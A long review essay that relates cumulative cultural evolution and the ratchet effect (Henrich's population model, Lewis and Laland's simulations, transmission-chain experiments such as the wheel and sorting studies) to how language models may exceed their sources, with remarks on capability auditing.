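# Cumulative culture and language models: does the ratchet effect explain abilities that no single author has, and what follows for auditing?

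## The ratchet effect, language model training, and the question that joins them

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write mainly by predicting text that people have already written. Its developers gather a very large body of text, called a corpus, that includes encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code, and adjust the program until its predictions are good. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the transcripts. The result is surprising because, as they point out, a model that imitates human data has no obvious reason to beat those humans at what they were trying to do.

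Chatbots raise the same puzzle on a much larger scale. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. Each subject was understood by someone whose writing is in the corpus, but probably nobody understood all three.

Human culture offers a possible explanation, because it also produces skills that no individual could have invented alone. Over generations, people invent things, learn from one another and improve on what they learned. Anthropologists and psychologists call this process cumulative cultural evolution. They call the keeping of improvements, so that later learners start from them, the ratchet effect. Since that process produced the corpus, the ratchet may also explain what the models can do. The answer matters because people who must judge how capable a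 model is need to know where its abilities come from and how far beyond its sources they might reach.

### The ratchet effect

The idea that human achievements owe more to time and joint effort than to individual genius dates to Mandeville's *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), according to *Cumulative Culture*, an encyclopedia entry by Derex (2026). The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993 to explain why human traditions grow more complex from one generation to the next, while animal traditions do not appear to. In Tomasello's account, someone invents a primitive version of a tool or practice, a later user improves it, and others adopt the improved version, perhaps without change for many generations, until someone improves it again. This is called the ratchet effect because each improvement is kept, much as a ratchet's angled teeth let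 a wheel turn in only one direction.

The ratchet depends on learners copying what others do. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, explain this with stone tools. Suppose an early hominid discovers by luck that striking rocks together produces useful flakes. Its companions spend time near the same rocks, and some of them make the same discovery for themselves. A tradition of flake-making can last a long time this way, but it cannot improve. If one talented individual finds a way to make a sharper flake, the others do not pick it up, because each of them still learns from the rocks alone. But if the young watch the toolmaker and copy the movements, the new technique survives its inventor, and the next improvement starts from there. After enough of these improvements, the group has a technique that none of its members could have invented.

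The ratchet effect requires selection as well as copying, because people can copy bad techniques as faithfully as good ones. Selection here means any process by which better variants are copied or kept more often than worse ones. Derex stresses that learners have to keep beneficial changes over others, and that they often do this by copying whoever appears most successful.

Researchers have used the term "cumulative" loosely enough to cause real confusion. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the definitions in use and extracted four core criteria, which they take to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

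1. Somebody produces a new or modified behaviour (or a product of behaviour, such as a tool).
2. Others acquire it through social learning.
3. It improves performance on some measure that matters to those who use it.
4. These steps repeat, so that performance keeps improving over time.

The last criterion excludes some socially learned traditions. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat has developed the practice further, so the tradition is social but not cumulative. Fashions in first names also change through social learning, but they fail the test of improvement because new names work no better than the ones before.

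Homing pigeons, on the other hand, pass. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one bird learned a route home over twelve flights and then flew it twelve times with a naive partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer, and continued this for five "generations". The chains finished with shorter routes than single birds or fixed pairs that had flown the same journey repeatedly. The pigeons' ratchet has a limit, though, because a straight route can't be made any shorter.

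Human culture has no such obvious stopping point. Mesoudi and Thornton describe this with five extended criteria: skills that depend on earlier skills, branching into separate lineages, recombination across lineages, the reuse of a trait for a new purpose, and the creation of new goals for later inventions to serve. They found no evidence of any of these in other species, and they suspect that the extended criteria account for human success more than the core ones do. This complicates using "the ratchet" to explain language models, because a process that only refines one skill towards a fixed optimum could not have produced an encyclopedia. Recombination probably matters most here, because when a model surprises us, one thing it might be doing is combining what different people knew.

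### How a language model learns, and how people check what it can do

Developers build a model in stages. The longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the corpus. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example "The cat is on the", which the model has to continue. Its parameters, or internal settings, start out random, so its first guesses are no better than chance. After each guess, the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After billions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text.

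How much a model has to learn to predict text depends on the text. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that predicting "morning" after "Good" takes little more than a table of word frequencies. Predicting well across recipes, quarrels and scientific findings takes far more, and they argue that a powerful enough learner ends up with a model of whatever produced the text. But the model is trained to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so training also rewards it for predicting mistakes that are common in the corpus.

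A trained model gives a probability for every possible next token, and something has to turn those probabilities into a choice. That is the role of the sampling temperature. At temperature $T$, the software raises each learned probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. At temperature one, it samples from those probabilities and is right six times in ten. At temperature one half, Canberra's probability rises to about 78%, and close to zero the model answers Canberra practically every time. Lowering the temperature favours whichever answer was already most likely, without changing the model itself. If Sydney had held the 60%, a low temperature would have made the model wrong practically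 every time. Temperature matters to the puzzle because Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature can let a model outperform the sources it imitates.

A pretrained model is not especially likely to produce helpful or truthful text, so developers follow pretraining with post-training, which is further training on chosen examples, human ratings or automatically checked answers. In the version with human ratings, as Millière and Buckner describe it, people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model is trained to predict the rankings, and developers then adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. With automatic checking, a program replaces the raters. It may compare a final answer with a known solution or run code against a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that passed.

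This gives an ability in a finished chatbot two possible origins. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) lists both as reasons why human performance is not an upper limit: models train on far more text than any person sees, and reinforcement learning can reward good responses that no human had to demonstrate. The paper compares this use of reinforcement learning to the techniques behind superhuman play at Go. The ratchet effect bears most directly on the text, so crediting it with everything a chatbot can do leaves out post-training. But the effects of pretraining and post-training are hard to separate because, as Lupyan and colleagues note, the supervised part of post-training works only if the pretrained model is already large and capable enough.

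In a capability audit, auditors try to establish what a model can do, including abilities it does not show by default. A developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator might want an audit before release, for instance to check whether the model could help somebody break into a computer network. Auditors can study the model's outputs or its training data. When they study outputs, they use elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated sampling or extra training to bring out the model's full ability.

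The chess result shows that imitators can beat their sources, so an auditor who treats the skill of the best authors in the corpus on a given subject as a ceiling can underrate a model. An auditor can also overrate a model by trusting its test score, because a high score may show only memory if the corpus contained the test questions. Millière and Buckner discuss this problem under the name of data contamination.

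### Three ways to exceed an author

"A capability that no single author possesses" could mean at least three things, and each may need its own explanation.

Having abilities that no single author has could mean covering more subjects than any one author does. A chatbot that can discuss both Dostoevsky and cryptography has this breadth, but a public library has it too, and breadth alone needs no special explanation. A model's ability to answer a legal question as the lawyers in its corpus would does need explaining, because many other people in the corpus have also written about the law. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and they say it requires people to write more about the subjects they know than about the ones they get wrong.

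It could also mean making fewer errors than any single author on topics they all cover. Suppose a hundred people each score about 90% on a long test, making random mistakes independently of one another. The most common answer to each question will almost always be right. Abreu and colleagues call this kind of gain in a model skill denoising, and compare it to a vote. The gain depends on people making different mistakes, because a vote can't correct a misconception they share.

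Or it could mean answers that no author could give. Abreu and colleagues imagine a cryptographer and a lawyer working out together whether an embargo on an algorithm would be legal, which neither could settle alone. They call it skill generalization when a model combines knowledge that no single source brought together. Auditors have most reason to worry about this kind of ability, because there may be no document in the corpus and no outside expert to check the answer against.

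It is also the hardest to establish, because of the word "could". Perhaps the cryptographer could have done it after a week with a law textbook. Studies of culture face the same difficulty. Mesoudi and Thornton observe that nobody can really test what a person could invent alone, since every participant has already learned a lifetime of culture and the experiments last a few hours at most. Claims about what no author could have written depend on a similar baseline, which nobody has measured.

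The ratchet effect explains how people come to have skills that they could not have invented. Boyd and Richerson give the example of the !Kung San of the Kalahari, who need to know which plants are edible, how to find water and how to make arrow poison. No !Kung individual could have invented all of this, but individuals do learn it. The ratchet also doesn't explain how the chess model outplayed everybody it had learned from, because a learner who inherits perfectly and adds nothing only matches the best of its teachers.

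### Two claims to test

The suggestion that the ratchet explains these abilities therefore needs splitting into two claims.

One claim is that the ratchet made the corpus richer than any one mind. There are good reasons to believe this. Lupyan and colleagues describe the abstractions in a language as "the iterated output of collective minds". Their clearest example is number words. Very few people, if any, could invent a system of words for exact quantities, yet children pick one up as they learn to talk. People who lack number words struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live in a numerate society. If this is right, a model inherits generations of work through vocabulary alone, even without textbooks in its training data.

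I'm not sure how much the ratchet effect explains, because a model might learn many of the same abilities from a large collection of text that didn't build on earlier work.

A million private diaries would cover more ground than any one diarist could, even if none of the writers had read another's work. Averaging also works on independent guesses. The ratchet effect therefore helps explain a model's abilities only if accumulated improvement makes a difference that the number of authors does not. Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on nonlinguistic data. That would test whether language matters but leave open whether its cumulative history does.

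The other claim is that training is itself a turn of the ratchet, in which a model learns from what earlier generations left in the corpus and builds on it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) leans toward this claim, describing language models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents in it. However, social learning is only one of the four steps in Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, objects that training still depends mainly on fixed corpora and ever larger models, which leaves little room for anything to accumulate through interaction. Sahin likewise asks whether the models add significant modifications or mostly repeat existing knowledge. Another view is that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or print, and that the people who use them do the ratcheting.

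Millière and Buckner argue for an even stricter standard, that to take part in the ratchet a model would have to recognize that a solution is new and explain how it improves on earlier ones. They point to AlphaZero, a program whose Go and chess strategies human players had to reverse-engineer before anyone could teach them. Some of their doubts concerned what models could do in early 2024 and are now out of date. The requirement for understanding is also disputable, because pigeons meet the core criteria without explaining anything to each other, and Derex reports that selective copying can improve a technology even when the people using it do not understand why it works.

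The ratchet effect may have produced the knowledge in the corpus, and training may add improvements of its own, but either could be true without the other. If training only compresses the corpus, an auditor who knew the corpus well would have a fair idea of what to look for in the model. If training adds improvements, some of the model's abilities will have no counterpart in any document, and the auditor will have to find them by testing the model.

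## Mathematical models of how culture accumulates or is lost

If the ratchet effect explains what language models can do, it matters what makes the ratchet work. Accurate copying, selection, large populations and luck all seem to play a part. Working out how much each contributes, and whether one can replace another, takes mathematical models rather than a verbal account, and the results hold only under the models' assumptions. The best known of these models was first developed to explain a puzzle about Tasmania.

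Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, puts the Tasmanians' toolkit at about 24 items when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. Part of the gap arose because the Tasmanians had lost tools they once made. Bone tools appear in Tasmanian sites at least 18,000 years old, grow rarer from about 8,000 years ago and vanish about 3,500 years ago. Henrich proposed that the cause was a smaller pool of people learning from one another, rather than a decline in intelligence, and he built a model to show that this alone could make a population lose its harder skills.

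### Copying the best person

The model describes one skill, such as making fishhooks, in a population of $N$ people. In every generation, all $N$ learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, whose skill level is $z_h$. Most learners end up worse than their teacher because they miss or misremember details, but a few end up better through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

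Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, which statisticians use for extreme events such as floods. Two numbers determine where the curve sits and how wide it is:

- $\alpha$ is the typical loss in copying, so a learner's most likely result is $z_h - \alpha$. Skills that are hard to imitate have a large $\alpha$.
- $\beta$ is the spread of the results. It is large when people who watch the same teacher come away with very different ideas of what to do.

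The long upper tail raises the mean result above the most likely one by $0.577\beta$, where 0.577 is Euler's constant, so the average loss in copying is $\alpha - 0.577\beta$.

A generation then goes as follows. Learners pick the best of $N$ people, who stands on average $\beta \ln N$ above the population mean. They copy that person and lose $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ on average. The change in mean skill is the gain from choosing well minus the loss from copying badly:

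$$\Delta \bar z = \beta \ln N - (\alpha - 0.577\beta) = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners at which a skill holds steady:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the threshold is about 616 learners when $\alpha = 7$ and about 4,550 when $\alpha = 9$. The skill improves every generation if the number of learners is above the threshold and decays if it is below.

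Mesoudi, in the online tutorial *Model 9*, uses these two values of $\alpha$ to model the Tasmanian case, with a population that falls from 5,000 to 1,000 learners. By the formula, the easier skill still improves after the fall, but by 0.5 per generation instead of 2.1. The harder skill, which had been gaining 0.1 per generation, now loses 1.5. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer during the millennia in which bone tools disappeared.

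The threshold exists because learners rarely surpass the teacher. When $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$, a learner has about one chance in 1,100 of doing so. In a group of ten, that happens about once in 110 generations, and the group loses far more skill between these successes than it gains from them. In a population of 5,000, four or five learners do so every generation, and everybody in the next generation copies the best of them.

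In the model, errors therefore lower the average through $\alpha$, and through $\beta$ they supply the improvements that selection retains.

Each additional learner helps less than the one before, because the change per generation depends on the logarithm of $N$. Multiplying the number of learners by ten adds only about $2.3\beta$ to that change. The basic model also lets skills improve for ever, which no real skill does. Mesoudi suggests making $\alpha$ rise as the skill becomes more advanced, since advanced skills are harder to pass on. Progress then stops when $\alpha$ reaches $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)$. With $\beta = 1$, this limit on $\alpha$ is about 7.5 for 1,000 learners and 9.1 for 5,000.

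### The same model without selection

Suppose now that learners can't tell who is skilled, and each copies somebody at random. The errors in copying stay as they were. A randomly chosen teacher has average skill on average, so learners gain nothing by their choice and the $\beta \ln N$ term vanishes:

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + 0.577\beta$$

For $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$, this is a loss of about 6.4 per generation, however large the population. Henrich does not report this result, but it follows from his assumptions. It agrees with a case he does discuss, in which each learner has only one person to copy, because $\ln 1$ is zero.

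| Number of learners | Easier skill ($\alpha = 7$), copying the best | Harder skill ($\alpha = 9$), copying the best | Easier skill, copying at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −3.8 | −6.4 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −6.4 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.4 | +5.4 | −6.4 |

*Change in mean skill per generation, from the formulas above, with $\beta = 1$.*

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a later paper by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, puts the change at zero. It uses an extension of the model in which people copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and their own parents otherwise. The extension multiplies the original formula by $p$, so if everybody copies their parents, skill neither rises nor falls. The discrepancy arises because, in the extension, copying a parent involves no loss. If children garble what their parents do as much as they garble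 what anyone else does, skill falls by 6.4 per generation, so it does not accumulate under either assumption.

However, selection has a large effect even when only some learners are selective. If half the learners copy the best person and half copy at random, with the same errors throughout, the threshold at most doubles, from 616 to about 1,230. This is because the half who copy the best form a population of their own. The others are less skilled but improve at the same rate, since some of the people they copy have learned from the best.

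In this model, having more people leads to improvement only because it gives selection more to choose from. If the same holds for writing, the best techniques in a corpus with a million authors are good because readers, editors and users kept the better versions, and the number of authors mattered because it gave them more versions to compare.

The derivation applies only if each learner has a single teacher. A learner who could compare many teachers might cancel out their separate mistakes without knowing which teacher was best, as in the vote described earlier. Henrich and colleagues combine voting with selection in their example of a young hunter who picks the three best hunters in the community and does what most of them do.

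### Losing, modifying and combining traits

Because Henrich's model has only one skill, it can't show one invention feeding into another. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a whole repertoire. They left out individual people and kept a list of the cultural traits present in a group. Each group starts with two "seed traits", which are simple inventions that need no predecessor, and at most ten of these exist. The simulation then runs through 5,000 events of four kinds:

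- Novel invention adds another seed trait.
- Combination makes a new trait out of two existing ones.
- Modification makes a new variant of an existing trait, and the old version can survive beside it.
- Loss removes a trait.

The probabilities of the four events add up to one. Lewis and Laland varied them from run to run, with ten groups for each setting. Each trait has a usefulness score. A combined trait scores about as well as the better of its two source traits, and a modified trait about as well as the original, with a small random change up or down in both cases. To compare groups, Lewis and Laland merged measures such as the number, complexity and usefulness of traits into a single index of how cumulative each culture was.

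Culture accumulated only when loss made up at most half of all events, and it grew much richer as the loss rate dropped from 0.5 to 0.4. In separate regressions, the loss rate explained 75% of the variance in the index, the combination rate 30% and the modification rate 10%. Novel invention had no significant effect. These shares add up to more than 100% because the rates were tied together, so a run with more loss had less of everything else. Lewis and Laland therefore repeated the exercise with rates that varied independently. Loss was again the most important, but modification now had a larger effect than combination.

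They reason that traits last longer when people copy them accurately, and conclude that transmission fidelity is the key to cumulative culture. But the simulation doesn't model copying, and uses the loss rate as a proxy for fidelity. The threshold at one half is also partly a result of how the simulation is set up. Nearly every event either adds a trait or removes one, so at a loss rate of 0.6 the list shrinks on average, whatever the traits are like. At 0.4 it grows by roughly one trait every five events.

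The simulation also can't show what accurate copying would achieve without selection, because in every run less useful traits are more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland justify this assumption with evidence that people prefer to copy those who succeed. Even with this selection, when loss is low and modification is frequent, groups produce variants faster than they discard them. Poor variants then accumulate beside good ones, and no best method takes over. The same could happen in a library or corpus from which material is rarely removed.

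### The dispute over population size

Critics of Henrich's model have mostly disputed the idea that population size explains how complex a culture is. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that the effect depends on the unrealistic assumption that learners copy the best person. They rely on simulations from Vaesen's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012). When Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal distribution, the effect of population size weakened but did not disappear.

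Vaesen then turned to a model by Powell, Shennan and Thomas, in which children learn from a parent and may later switch to a better teacher, favouring the most skilled. When he had them choose the other teacher at random instead, population size made almost no difference except in very small groups. When he had them follow whatever was most common, population size made no difference.

Vaesen also points out that assuming everyone copies the best person is cautious when explaining why a skill was lost, but not when explaining why it improved. A population that loses a skill under this assumption would surely also lose it with worse teachers, but the same assumption makes improvement too easy. This objection applies to the corpus because the corpus is a record of growth. Selection can drive such growth under Henrich's formula, but we need other evidence to determine how strong selection was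 in the history of any particular field.

The evidence on how people learn is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues cite several ethnographic studies in which people in small-scale societies learned mostly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues reply that children first learn from their parents but later update what they know if they see someone more successful, especially in skills at which people differ widely. Among the Aka, foragers of central Africa, people learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. Henrich and colleagues have the stronger case, because the model needs only a partial preference for successful teachers. A study of Siberian hunter-gatherers that Vaesen and colleagues themselves cite found such a preference alongside other ways of learning.

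Vaesen and colleagues make a stronger case on Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only artefact that the Tasmanians demonstrably stopped making, and that making one required little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first, so if this account is right, Tasmania is a poor example of it. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania to a separate paper and stressed that the theory does not depend on one case.

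Comparisons between societies have not settled whether population size affects cultural complexity. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that weighed population size against at least one other possible cause, such as environmental risk, and only two of them supported an effect of size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Laboratory results are also mixed. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people with access to more models of a paper plane failed to improve its flight over the generations.

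Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. The theory concerns the number of people who share information, which they call the effective population, and a small band with many outside contacts may belong to a very large one. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers usually have a census but seldom have data on who learns from whom. The effective population can also be much smaller than the headcount. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that it can drop substantially when many people learn from one person.

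Researchers also disagree about what complexity means. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, modelled skills whose parts depend on one another, so that a small error in one part can spoil the rest. They found an effect of population size only under some conditions. Henrich and colleagues respond that the effect does appear in that model when learners copy the best person. Where it disappears, they argue, the copying errors are so large that a learner's result has little to do with the teacher's, so the skill could hardly have become complex by copying.

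The two sides disagree less about what the ratchet needs than their tone suggests. In both Vaesen's simulations and the derivation above, population size has little effect on the level of a skill when learners don't prefer better teachers. But Henrich and colleagues cite a model by Lehmann, Aoki and Feldman in which larger populations keep more separate traits even with unbiased copying, because small populations lose traits by chance. A larger population alone could therefore broaden a corpus but would not improve the best method in it.

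### What counts as a faithful copy

The term "transmission fidelity" is more ambiguous than it appears in the models. In *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*, Charbonneau (2019) finds three meanings in the literature. Fidelity can be the similarity between a teacher's version and a learner's version on one occasion. It can be the tendency of a way of learning, such as imitation, to produce similar versions of a particular trait. Or it can be a general property of a species, as in the claim that humans copy more faithfully than chimpanzees do.

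Similarity depends on what the observer is interested in. Charbonneau imagines two archaeologists with the same pair of pots. One studies how people carried liquids and sees a close copy because the shape and material match, while the other studies decoration and sees a poor copy because the patterns differ. The same difficulty arises with stories. Researchers have compared versions of *Little Red Riding Hood* by the sequence of events and by 72 plot details, such as whether the villain is a wolf or an ogre. Texts can also be compared word by word, but this can miss a similarity in plot, since two versions may tell the same story with hardly a phrase in common.

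The measures can't be converted into one another either. For example, linguists can count the letters that have to change to turn one word into another, while archaeologists measure the notches of an arrowhead in degrees. Charbonneau accepts explanations that refer to the fidelity of a particular trait, but criticizes the general claim that humans have cumulative culture because they copy with higher fidelity overall, since nobody has a common scale on which to test it.

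This weakens Lewis and Laland's conclusion more than it weakens their simulation. They acknowledge that no data exist on the fidelity of different kinds of social learning, so the step from "traits must last" to "humans copy accurately enough" is only plausible. Henrich's model avoids this problem because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are specific to a skill and measured in units of performance. In his model, a learner who makes an equally good fishhook by a different method has lost nothing.

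Cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed, holds that traditions can be stable without faithful copying. On this view, people mostly reconstruct what they learn from partial evidence, using their memory, their background knowledge and the materials to hand. Their reconstructions tend to drift towards certain forms, called attractors. For example, if someone asks a friend to copy a wobbly five-pointed star, the friend will probably draw a regular one. In a long chain of such friends, the star survives even though nobody reproduces the wobbles.

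A simple calculation shows how an attractor can stabilise a tradition. If each learner adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to what the teacher did, then after 100 generations the tradition is typically about $10\sigma$ from where it began. If each learner also moves halfway towards an attractor, each copy is less faithful to the teacher, but the tradition typically stays within about $1.2\sigma$ of the attractor for as long as it lasts.

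Henrich's model is compatible with part of this, since skill can accumulate in it even though the probability of an exact copy is zero. But besides stability, a ratchet requires the group to keep improvements, and attraction helps only if people drift towards the improved version. In mathematics they often do, because a student who forgets a step of a proof can work it out again.

Henrich's example of the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego is different. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and small errors ruined the result. A learner who filled the gaps with guesses would probably make a simpler, worse arrow. For skills like this, the pull towards an attractor helps make $\alpha$ large, and only accurate copying or strong selection can offset it.

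### Refining known phenomena and exploiting new ones

All these models leave out a type of accumulation that Derex considers essential to human culture. In this type, which Derex calls Type II, people begin to exploit natural phenomena that they had not used before. In Type I, they get better at using phenomena that they already exploit. Generations of archers who improve the wood, string and shape of a bow are refining their use of elasticity, which is Type I. Gunpowder is an example of Type II because it drives a projectile by combustion, and no amount of work on bows would have led to it. Derex attributes the open-endedness of human culture to Type II, because the returns from refining the use of a fixed set of phenomena eventually run out.

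Henrich's model describes Type I accumulation. It has a single scale of skill, on which a better fishhook ranks higher. The homing pigeons' increasingly short routes fit the same description.

The distinction also affects how much we can conclude from Lewis and Laland's result about novel invention. Groups in their model can find at most ten seed traits. Once a group has them all, novel invention can add nothing more, so we would expect combination and modification to account for most later progress. Simulations with 20 seed traits gave similar results, but a group can exhaust those too. Lewis and Laland caution that their model doesn't include inventors who create something complex from scratch. The model supports the view that recombination drives progress among things people already know how to do, but it can't show how people come to add seed traits beyond the fixed set.

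## Experiments in which people pass on skills and designs

The dispute over population size has lasted partly because researchers seldom know who learned from whom. In an experiment, they can decide this. Most experiments on the ratchet use a transmission chain, in which each participant learns from the output of the one before. For example, the first person builds a tower without help, and the next person sees that tower before building another. Each position in the chain counts as a generation.

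Every participant is new to the task and has the same amount of time, so practice can't explain why later participants do better than earlier ones. Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, contrast this design with closed groups, in which the same people work on a problem throughout. Closed groups usually improve too, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from members learning from one another and how much from their own experience with the task.

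Even everyday tasks can produce a ratchet. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes experiments by Caldwell and Millen in which paper aeroplanes flew further and spaghetti towers got taller over successive attempts, although a different person made each attempt.

It is harder to test whether a chain gets further than one person would in the same total time. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, doubt that the comparison can be entirely fair. Someone who works for as long as a whole chain gets quicker with practice and can remember every failed attempt, whereas members of a chain usually see only part of what their predecessors tried. But the lone participant may also get bored.

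### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran the best-known experiment on understanding in Lille and published it in 2019. They asked 140 students to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start. Each participant had five tries, saw the speed after each, and passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

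In the 14 chains that passed on only this information, the average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their five tries, participants predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. They averaged 4.6 correct answers in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, so their understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

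In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for their successor. This made no clear difference to the speed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both spin and balance, and 18 received one that mentioned neither. People whose inherited theory covered only one of the two mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they ended up knowing more about that factor and less about the other.

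These chains improved even though each learner had only one person to copy, a case in which Henrich's model predicts decline. This is probably because the experimenters gave learners the exact settings, so nothing was lost in copying, and each learner could then test five wheels. Selection took place among one person's attempts instead of among teachers.

Two teams replicated the finding that the wheels get faster but disputed the result about understanding. Osiurak and colleagues, who ran their replication in Lyon, explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that the original test offered "no difference" as a third answer to every question, and that this answer was always wrong. They wrote a longer test without that option and found that understanding rose along with speed.

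In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with 90 participants in Gothenburg. Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed. But participants' written theories became more accurate over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong thing, because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

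The claim that understanding stays flat while technology improves therefore looks weak. The more modest claim that people can improve a design and pass it on with a partial or mistaken idea of why it works still holds, though they do need some idea. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin points out that the students in Lille avoided changes that would have made both spin and acceleration worse, so they were not tinkering at random.

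Henrich's example from outside the laboratory is manioc, a root that can be poisonous unless people prepare it properly. Communities have passed on the preparation for generations without knowing what several of the steps are for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that this works only while conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out, nobody can replace a step without knowing why it matters.

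People also write such practices down, often with explanations of why they work. A corpus can contain a working method alongside a wrong explanation of it, and a language model that imitates the corpus may learn both. If so, a model that explains a method poorly may still be able to carry it out.

### Choosing whom to copy

The wheel chains gave participants no choice of teacher. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, tested what such a choice adds, with 3,450 people in 20 populations. Participants had to sort six images into a hidden order with as few comparisons as possible. They could compare two images at a time, and the two swapped places if they were in the wrong order.

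The first generation worked alone. In each of the next eleven generations, 15 new people per population could pick up to three demonstrators from a sample of eight members of the previous generation. In half of the populations, but not the other half, they could see how well these eight had scored.

Two methods were far more common than any others, and computer scientists know both:

- Selection sort compares the first position with every later one, then the second with every later one, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons and always works.
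- Gnome sort compares neighbours. When two images swap, the participant follows the moved image back along the row until it stops swapping, then returns to where the sweep began. It can take as few as five comparisons, but people find it harder to describe and learn.

Only 13% of the first generation used gnome sort. It was easy to lose, because about 65% of the people who learned from a high-scoring demonstrator did not become high scorers themselves. Yet gnome sort came to dominate eight of the ten populations in which participants could see scores, while selection sort dominated nine of the ten in which they could not. Average performance, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.33 in the first generation to 0.51 in the last four generations with visible scores and 0.43 without.

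This is good evidence that selection can make up for inaccurate transmission, as Henrich's model implies. Most learners failed to master the better method, but so many of them sought out its users that it spread anyway. Without visible scores, the populations settled on the method that was easiest to pass on. They still did better than the first generation, probably because participants also practised and because selection sort is intuitive enough to reconstruct from a poor demonstration.

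Thompson and colleagues also had people work alone for 52 trials, the same number as four generations combined. These people did worse than the participants who could see scores but better than those who could not. Extra practice therefore helped more than learning from others without knowing who was good.

Readers of a corpus rarely have an accurate score beside each author's name, so selection in written culture must be weaker than in this experiment. Readers can use reputation instead. Derex and colleagues review experiments in which people copied prestigious participants only if they could not observe success directly and prestige was a reliable sign of it.

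### Larger groups and partly connected ones

Derex and colleagues compared chains with groups by having 570 people combine simple items into tools and use the tools to make virtual totem poles. A record of each person's discoveries showed others how to repeat them. Scores rose over the four generations of a chain, and groups of four did better than groups of two. But a group of four does twice as much work as a pair, so the raw scores do not show how much sharing contributed.

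An experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of the number of teachers. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the experimenters compared chains in which a newcomer could learn from one person with chains in which each of five newcomers could learn from five people. On complex tasks such as tying knots, skill accumulated much further with five teachers.

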